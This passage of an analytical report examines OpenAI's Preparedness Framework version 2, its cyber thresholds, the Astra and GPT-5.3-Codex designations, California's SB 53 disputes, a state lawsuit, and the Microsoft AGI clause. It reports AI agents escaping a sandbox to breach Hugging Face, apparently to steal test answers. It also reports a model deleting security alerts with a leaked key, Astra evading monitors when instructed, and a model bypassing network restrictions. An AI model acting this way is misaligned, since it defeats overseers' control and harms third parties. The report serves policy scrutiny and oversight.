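Version 2 tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify, citing its definition of severe harm. That is hard to reconcile with the beta, which described critical persuasion as a "powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy would have justified the decision better, since propaganda usually works gradually and opponents can answer it.

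Under the beta, OpenAI could not have released a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" until safeguards brought its score down to medium. Version 2 imposes no duties at any level of persuasive ability. OpenAI instead relies on its rules against using its products for political campaigning and on investigations of misuse.

OpenAI also split up its model autonomy category. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, while long-range autonomy and the ability to survive and replicate became research categories. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack through a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI studies research categories but sets no High or Critical level for them, saying it did not yet understand these threats well enough to measure them rigorously.

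In the beta, a model was Critical if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems despite the security in place at the time. Version 2 has no separate level for that ability. Autonomy matters mainly for models that are already High or Critical in a tracked field, because OpenAI must then report on its safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own. A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about how the autonomy provisions apply to a model rated High in cybersecurity.

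OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is much higher than Anthropic's threshold for AI research. A model reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The second condition requires progress to be five times as fast, while Anthropic's threshold requires it to double. The baselines differ, but a speedup of about two times, like the one METR estimated at Anthropic, would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold condition.

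### Adjusting to a rival's release

Version 2 also added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements in a field if another developer releases a High or Critical system in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

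The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, while they still inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. The danger is that if several companies adopt such clauses, they could repeatedly lower their safeguards in response to one another. Suppose OpenAI scores 10 for protection, company B scores 4 and company C scores 1. OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective than B. If B then dropped to 2 because of C, OpenAI could drop to 3. Each reduction might add little risk compared with what was already available.

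The Safety Advisory Group also routinely considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This provision is less noticeable than the adjustment clause but may matter more, because a competitor's careless release could make weaker safeguards seem sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing an adjustment.

### The wording of High and Critical in cybersecurity

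An exploit is a piece of code or a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. The definitions in version 2 break down as follows:

| Level | Phrase | Meaning | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Attackers no longer lack something, such as skilled people, that limits how many attacks they can make | How much easier attacks must become |
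| High | "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | The model automates a whole attack on a target with decent defenses | What counts as "reasonably" |
| High | "discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | The model finds and uses flaws that would help in a real attack | Which flaws are relevant enough |
| Critical | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | The exploits work, and they include the most serious kinds | How many of each kind |
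| Critical | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Success in a laboratory or on one weak program is not enough | How many is "many", and which systems are critical |
| Critical | "without human intervention" | The model needs no help from a person along the way | Whether a person may choose the target and set up the tools |
| Critical | "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" | Given only a general goal, the model plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target | How new the strategy must be |

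A model reaches High if it can automate either whole attacks or the discovery and use of flaws. It reaches Critical if it can either produce the zero-day exploits or carry out the novel attacks. The High definition lists its two conditions after the word "including", so a model could also reach High by removing some other bottleneck.

The beta framework's Critical level required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", so a model would have stayed below that level if there was even one program it could not break. OpenAI later changed "all" to "many", which made Critical much easier to reach, but its explanation of the threshold still refers to exploits "for all software".

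### GPT-5.3-Codex and High as a precaution

OpenAI first applied the High cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. Anthropic had applied the same rule-out standard to Claude Opus 4. Version 2 of OpenAI's Framework does not require this standard and calls for a "holistic judgment" on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

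OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to operate at scale or avoid detection. It tested for these skills with professional hacking puzzles, an emulated computer network and CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. Each test was easier than a real operation in some way. For example, the puzzles followed scripted paths, and the emulated network had no defenders watching for intruders.

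OpenAI therefore considered success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

The gap between GPT-5.2-Codex and its successor may have been small. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the necessary consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on that test and its successor scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so if it tested both models this way, their results differed by about three of 102 attempts. Such a small difference makes caution about the newer model sensible, but the same caution might have been warranted for GPT-5.2-Codex.

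### The evidence on Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations. OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

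On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the main evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws.
- OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Developers had disclosed them between June and August 2026. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, and wrote much less text to do it. It also found and used two zero-day flaws.
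- In an assessment led by experts, Astra attacked a hardened browser. It built a chain of exploits that took effect when the browser opened a web page file, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer.
- In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

The ExploitBench score is little evidence of zero-day capability, because the flaws were already known. The other results are much stronger evidence of "functional zero-day exploits", but they do not clearly meet every part of the definition. OpenAI describes successes against a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, which are few for a definition that requires "many" critical systems. It also explains the threshold as finding and exploiting flaws without a person "guiding each step". This is a weaker requirement than "without human intervention",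 because a person could intervene occasionally without guiding each step.

OpenAI may have had more evidence than it described, or it may have read the definition broadly. A broad reading was the cautious choice, since it led to stricter duties. But the definition is vague enough that the company could read it narrowly for a later model.

OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with limited cyber features. A small group of testers got its most advanced cyber capabilities, and OpenAI planned to offer them more widely through Daybreak Blue, its access program for defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards for other users might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

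### Did OpenAI follow its own text?

Version 2 allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and OpenAI concluded that Astra's did. *Path to Astra* does not justify the release by pointing to a competitor, so OpenAI does not appear to have relied on the adjustment clause.

The published evidence on the safeguards is mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had an 8.5% chance on each of 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

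1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 83%

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring to catch requests that the model fails to refuse. The calculation still shows why the company could not rely on refusals alone.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems when given very hard or impossible hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to. This weakens one of the protections OpenAI relies on if the model misbehaves.

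The rules on development are harder to reconcile with what OpenAI did. At Critical, version 2 requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), however, reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" the Framework. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It then continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28.

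OpenAI's best defense is that it did not classify Astra as Critical until September 1, when it already had new requirements in place. The framework requires additional safeguards for a model that is only forecast to reach Critical, and OpenAI had introduced them. But in February, OpenAI applied all the High safeguards simply because it could not rule out High. If it had treated Critical the same way in August, it would have had to stop developing Astra until it had specified the Critical standard.

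It is also unclear whether OpenAI has specified that standard. OpenAI's two stated aims in *Path to Astra* were to prevent attackers from using Astra for serious cyberattacks and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It described many safeguards but did not publish a general standard that another Critical model would have to meet. The Framework does not require OpenAI to publish one, so it could have an internal standard that outsiders cannot check.

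OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the Framework before any of its models became Critical, but it designated and released Astra under version 2. The stated expectation was not a binding promise. Even so, the release fits the wording better than the continued development does.

### The announced rewrite

On August 18, after the first warning about Astra but before its designation, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident and the evidence on Astra as the reasons for a broader approach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had not been monitoring the model involved in the incident, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

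OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models "of Sol capability or higher". The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. This new threshold uses a named model as the yardstick, as the White House's 2023 list did. OpenAI did not explain how it would compare GPT-5.6 Sol with a model that was better at programming but worse at hacking.

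Who will propose the new wording is also uncertain. Under the beta Framework, a Preparedness team ran the evaluations, reported monthly and could propose changes. Version 2 no longer sets out the team's duties. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these arguments would be "safety cases", the structured arguments about risk that companies make in fields such as aviation. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

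OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's current process. A model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to move to external release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review determinations, whereas version 2 of the Preparedness Framework makes the group responsible for reviewing every covered release.

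These reviews can stop a model whatever its capability level. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, says that a model in training got around its network restrictions on September 20 and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

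OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement for version 2 by the time of the November post. Its current practice is stricter than version 2 in several ways, but the company has not yet said publicly what safeguards the next Critical model will need.

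## Disputes over what OpenAI's thresholds mean under California law

OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework as a voluntary policy, but since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A dispute over a framework's wording can therefore become a dispute over whether the developer broke the law. Critics accused OpenAI of breaching its framework in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and again in July, after its models attacked Hugging Face.

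### How a company's policy becomes a legal duty

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally, such as a model getting around human oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten.

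A company's legal duty is therefore only as strict as the wording of its own commitments. Suppose company A promises to test every frontier model for 30 days before release, and company B promises "appropriate" testing. If both stop testing after 20 days, A has broken California law and B probably hasn't.

Companies can change their frameworks and must review them at least once a year. After a "material modification", a company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law does not expressly require it to publish the change before acting on it, so a company could apparently loosen a rule on March 1, release a model under the looser rule on March 2 and publish the change on March 30. Anthropic's own policy requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

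A large developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, though the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a missing safeguard could count as one violation or as a separate one for each model that lacks it.

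### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, with a precautionary High rating in cybersecurity. Soon afterward, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that a High cyber rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

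A High cyber rating triggers several protections under the Preparedness Framework, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* One is protection against misaligned behavior when OpenAI uses the model heavily for internal research. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added the condition that the model can also act for long periods without human direction:

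| | Preparedness Framework, as critics read it | OpenAI's note in the system card |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers misalignment safeguards | High cyber capability | High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Where they apply | Large-scale internal use | Large-scale internal use |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Required | Not required, because OpenAI found no long-range autonomy |

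OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that High cyber capability was enough by itself. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

OpenAI's reading makes sense as a view of the danger, because a model needs persistence as well as hacking skill to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage months of research. The framework's wording also gives the reading some support. It separately requires OpenAI to report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High capability, and this provision would add little in cybersecurity if every High cyber model already needed such safeguards. But the provision could still matter for a model rated High only in biology,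 so the critics' reading does not make it pointless.

The critics' reading is closer to the text than OpenAI's. When OpenAI describes the "impression" it calls misleading, it fairly summarizes what an ordinary reader would understand. The broader duty also has a sensible purpose, since safeguards against a model that evades its developer are most useful if they are in place before anyone has proved that the model can do so.

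Which reading was right mattered a great deal, because OpenAI monitored internal use of its models only after the fact and conceded in the same system card that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. Under its narrower reading, OpenAI did not need any safeguards. It could instead have accepted that the duty applied and argued that the model's limited autonomy made lighter safeguards sufficient, but it would then have had to defend those safeguards.

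### How OpenAI tested for autonomy

OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI said in the system card that it did not have robust tests or a robust threshold for long-range autonomy. It instead relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of technical tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer.

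Such tasks require some persistence, but the model does not have to pursue a plan for days or hide it from people trying to stop it. Even a high score could not establish that a model has long-range autonomy, though a very low score might be good evidence that it does not. Without a threshold, it is also unclear what result would have led OpenAI to the opposite conclusion.

Other results in the system card are mixed. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations under realistic constraints. In some of Irregular's other tests, the model requested hints or stopped early despite instructions not to. These results support OpenAI's position in the dispute.

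On the other side, the model completed 12 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. In one early simulation, the model triggered security alerts that blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had left the key there by mistake, and the model failed once OpenAI fixed this. Still, deleting alerts is the kind of behavior that misalignment safeguards are meant to stop.

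The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because leading a benchmark shows only that a model did better than its competitors.

OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two halves of its condition. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because tests had not demonstrated it. As a result, OpenAI's caution about hacking had no effect on the safeguards in dispute. If OpenAI had applied the rule-out standard to both, the poor quality of its autonomy tests would have been a reason to require the safeguards, even on its own reading of the framework. The framework does not require a rule-out standard, so using different standards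 does not by itself prove a breach.

### Ordinary meaning and the author's intent

A company's framework is an unusual text for a court to interpret. SB 53 gives it legal force, but no legislature voted on its wording and no other party agreed to it.

If a court treated the framework like a statute, it would start with the ordinary meaning of the words and give little weight to what a drafter privately intended. OpenAI would do no better if the court treated the framework like a contract, because California's Civil Code resolves remaining uncertainty in a contract against the party that caused it, and OpenAI wrote the entire framework.

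A more favorable comparison for OpenAI is a government agency interpreting its own regulation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court let federal judges keep deferring to agencies' readings of their own rules, but only if a rule is genuinely ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's expertise and considered judgment. OpenAI has expertise and knows which threats it had in mind. But unlike an agency, which interprets rules that bind others, OpenAI would be interpreting a rule that binds itself. If courts deferred to companies in this way, a company could publish a demanding framework and then read it narrowly whenever compliance became expensive.

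OpenAI could also argue that courts should read a text narrowly when violating it carries penalties, so that people have fair warning of what the law forbids. This principle is usually a good one, but it is much less persuasive when the defendant wrote the text.

A better argument for leniency is that SB 53 sets no minimum content, so a company that expects to be penalized for every imprecise promise may promise less, as company B does by promising only "appropriate" testing. The law partly addresses this problem by basing the penalty on severity. A court could hold OpenAI to the ordinary meaning of its words and impose a small penalty for an honest drafting mistake. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. That rule covers the act and not the frameworks written under it, but it makes a narrow reading harder to defend because the act specifically calls for companies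 to manage the risks of internal use.

### Was the system card an amendment?

If the framework already contained the autonomy condition, OpenAI's note only explained it. Otherwise, the note changed the rule by removing a required safeguard from a whole class of models, which is surely a material modification. OpenAI would then have had until March 7, 30 days after February 5, to publish the modified framework with a justification.

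The system card was public and gave some justification, but it was not a modified framework. OpenAI promised new wording only in "future versions", and it had apparently not published a replacement by mid-November. The note in the system card therefore probably fails as an amendment, so OpenAI needs to show that its reading of the original wording is correct.

Timing would be a problem even for a valid amendment. The misalignment safeguards apply to internal use, which can begin well before release. If OpenAI was already using GPT-5.3-Codex heavily in January, a change announced in February would not obviously excuse that earlier use.

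SB 53's good-faith exception protects only statements. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". If OpenAI honestly and reasonably believed this, the statement was lawful even if it was wrong. But the law has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its own framework, so OpenAI could still be liable for omitting the safeguards if its framework required them.

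OpenAI may have had another defense that it did not raise in its public reply. SB 53 requires a framework that applies to a company's "frontier models", and the system card gives no compute figure for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the model was below the 10^26 threshold, OpenAI could argue that the law did not cover how it treated the model. The state could answer that the penalty clause does not specify a model and covers any company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

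### The Hugging Face attack and the Critical level

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment meant to be isolated. Agents running on the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

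Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported Calvin's view. If they were right, OpenAI had to halt development until it specified Critical-level safeguards.

A model can qualify as Critical by developing zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems. Johnston acknowledged that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. The flaws in the Hugging Face attack might not have been severe enough, and OpenAI could insist on something like an exploit of the kernel, the core of an operating system. The phrase most naturally means that the model must be able to exploit even the worst kinds of flaw. The attack also involved only a few systems, which is hard to call "many".

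However, the definition concerns what a model can do, and the attack showed only the models' minimum ability. An agent has no reason to break into the kernel if an easier flaw gets it to its goal. The attack therefore did not prove that the models met this part of the definition, but it would have made Critical very difficult to rule out.

The critics have a stronger case under the other half of the definition, which covers a novel attack on a hardened target planned from only a general goal. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so they had less guidance than the definition allows. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Both methods are familiar, but it was new for hundreds of agents to coordinate such an attack themselves. It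 is debatable whether this makes the *strategy* novel and whether Hugging Face counts as hardened.

When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, OpenAI did not answer directly. A spokesperson called the attack "an unprecedented incident" and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, which implies that it had not classified the July models as Critical.

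In a lawsuit over the Critical level, the court would also have to decide whether the duty to halt begins when a model has the capability, even if OpenAI has not recognized it, or only when OpenAI decides that the model has it. The framework's reliance on OpenAI's "holistic judgment" supports the second interpretation. But a company could then avoid the duty by delaying its decision, so a court would probably have to require OpenAI to decide honestly and within a reasonable time. Under that requirement, the state could try to show that OpenAI had strong evidence and put off the decision, without having to prove that the model was Critical.

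The critics' complaint about the lower level is harder to answer. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, and the models involved in the attack reportedly operated by themselves for days. Johnston asked, in essence, where the safeguards were. If Sol had long-range autonomy, it met the condition that OpenAI added in February, and heavy internal use of it required misalignment safeguards even on OpenAI's reading.

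OpenAI could reply that testing a model is different from deploying it internally. That might excuse the test, but not any heavy use of Sol for ordinary research. The company could also reply that it learned about the autonomy only from the attack. This would be a reasonable defense against a charge of dishonesty, but it would mean OpenAI's tests had missed the one ability its February interpretation depended on.

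SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack as a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This category excludes behavior in an evaluation "designed to elicit" that behavior, but the exclusion probably would not apply, because a hacking test is not obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer. It is less clear whether escaping through a software flaw counts as deceptive.

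### The Attorney General's lawsuit

In February, the office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. In September, after the July attack, Bonta announced a formal investigation. He then served a subpoena, which the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. OpenAI responded that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organizations and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

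Bonta sued on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

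OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered the office's "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

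The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute but not SB 53. A violation of SB 53 could still, in principle, support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under other laws.

The state has practical reasons to use the older law. It is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Against a single defendant, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53:

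400 × $2,500 = $1,000,000

If a court counted each misled customer or unauthorized intrusion separately, the total could be much higher. The state is also seeking court orders to change OpenAI's conduct and make it give up profits, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties.

The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state avoid some arguments about the framework's wording. To show that OpenAI misled people about its testing, the state can compare the company's public assurances with what happened, without proving that Sol was Critical or that long-range autonomy was a condition. But if the state relies on the allegation about internal policies, OpenAI can dispute what those policies required.

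OpenAI has not conceded wrongdoing. It told CBS News that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Incidents at other developers may show that the problem is hard to solve, but they do not rebut the claim that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Which document is binding?

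In February, Nolan described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding under SB 53, but in July described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. The inconsistency reflects uncertainty about which commitments are binding, because companies can publish more than one safety document.

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary and can go further than the law. In addition to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for models covered by laws such as the EU's AI Act.

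A company with two documents would naturally argue that only the one it published for compliance is binding, because SB 53 refers to a developer's "own frontier AI framework" in the singular and companies need to know which promises carry penalties. Critics could answer that the law defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and that the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it.

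The company's argument is probably stronger if it has clearly labeled one document as its SB 53 framework and included everything the law requires. It is weaker if that document relies on the voluntary one for its thresholds or safeguards, because readers then need both to know what the company has promised. OpenAI's public reply in February addressed what the Preparedness Framework means, not whether it is binding, but the company could still argue in court that it is not.

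Whether a company has broken the law can depend on which document applies. A company might promise in its voluntary policy to halt development at a certain threshold, but promise only to "apply appropriate mitigations" in its compliance framework. If it reaches the threshold and continues, it has broken its voluntary promise but perhaps not its legal one. The voluntary policy still has some legal effect, because SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company that advertised the promise to halt without intending to keep it could be liable for the statement. The state would have a much harder case if the company meant the promise and later changed its mind.

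Separate documents have a legitimate use, because a company may be more willing to try an ambitious safety practice if it can abandon the practice without paying a penalty. But the ambitious document is likely to attract most of the public attention, so outsiders can easily mistake its promises for enforceable ones.

### What auditors could check in Illinois

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, uses its title phrase to describe California's approach: companies design their own safety practices, and government bodies check their claims. In both of OpenAI's disputes, outsiders lacked much of the information they needed to check the company's claims. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits to California's model.

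An auditor comparing a company's conduct with its framework could find much of this missing information. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor could find out how much OpenAI used the model internally, what safeguards it had at the time, and which test results the Safety Advisory Group saw before it judged the model's autonomy. For the July models, the auditor could find out what OpenAI knew about their hacking skills before the attack. The auditor could also look for drafts or internal guidance from before February 2026 that show whether OpenAI had intended the autonomy condition from the start.

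The auditor would still have to interpret the framework before deciding whether OpenAI had followed it. If auditors accepted each company's own interpretation, OpenAI would have passed on the February safeguards as long as its evidence on autonomy was sound. A careful auditor could report the result under both interpretations and leave the legal question to the state. Even then, checking a company's conduct against its own framework would not show whether the framework was any good. Company B, which promised only "appropriate" testing, would probably pass more easily than company A.

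## Artificial general intelligence as a contract term between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do. A party to a contract can sue over how the other party interprets its terms, and Microsoft had a great deal of money at stake in the definition of AGI. By contrast, under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties when a developer interprets its own safety framework too leniently.

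### Why Microsoft's license stopped at AGI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's description of its structure, under which the board determines when the company has attained AGI, and an AGI system "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".

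OpenAI presented the exclusion as protecting its mission. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses of AGI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* likewise explains that too much power could end up with one company if Microsoft had unrestricted access to OpenAI's technology after AGI was achieved. The exclusion also gave OpenAI bargaining power over its largest investor.

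Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes the clause as voiding Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The narrower wording quoted by Fortune excludes only the AGI system and leaves the license in force for earlier technology. On that reading, Microsoft could have kept selling the last model before AGI, though customers would soon have wanted the AGI system instead.

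### Four versions of the clause

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, has almost the same definition but refers to "a highly autonomous system", in the singular, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). If OpenAI had one system that outperformed lawyers, another that outperformed programmers and a dozen more for other occupations, together they might meet the Charter's definition, but it would be hard to argue that any one of them met the contract's.

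In a 2023 agreement, the companies reportedly added a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison quotes a December 2024 news report of this test, based on documents that OpenAI gave investors.

This test suited the investors, since Microsoft would keep its access until the technology could repay it. It had little to do with OpenAI's mission, because an excellent advertising system could pass without being general, and a system that outperformed people at nearly everything could fail if competitors with similar systems drove prices down to cost. The test was also less precise than the dollar figure suggests, because it concerned the *ability* to generate profits, and the reported wording does not specify over what period. A system that earns $5 billion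 a year would take 20 years to reach $100 billion.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare it prematurely. The companies changed this on October 28, 2025, in a deal that restructured OpenAI's for-profit business and gave Microsoft a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. Under the new terms, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025).

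The same agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This removed most of the original protection, because Microsoft would have access to the systems that the 2019 license was meant to exclude. The terms that still depended on AGI were mainly commercial. They covered the share of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. That access would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

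The revenue share alone gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early. For illustration, if OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft 20% of it, OpenAI would save $10 billion for each year the revenue share ended early. Microsoft would therefore want someone other than OpenAI to check the declaration.

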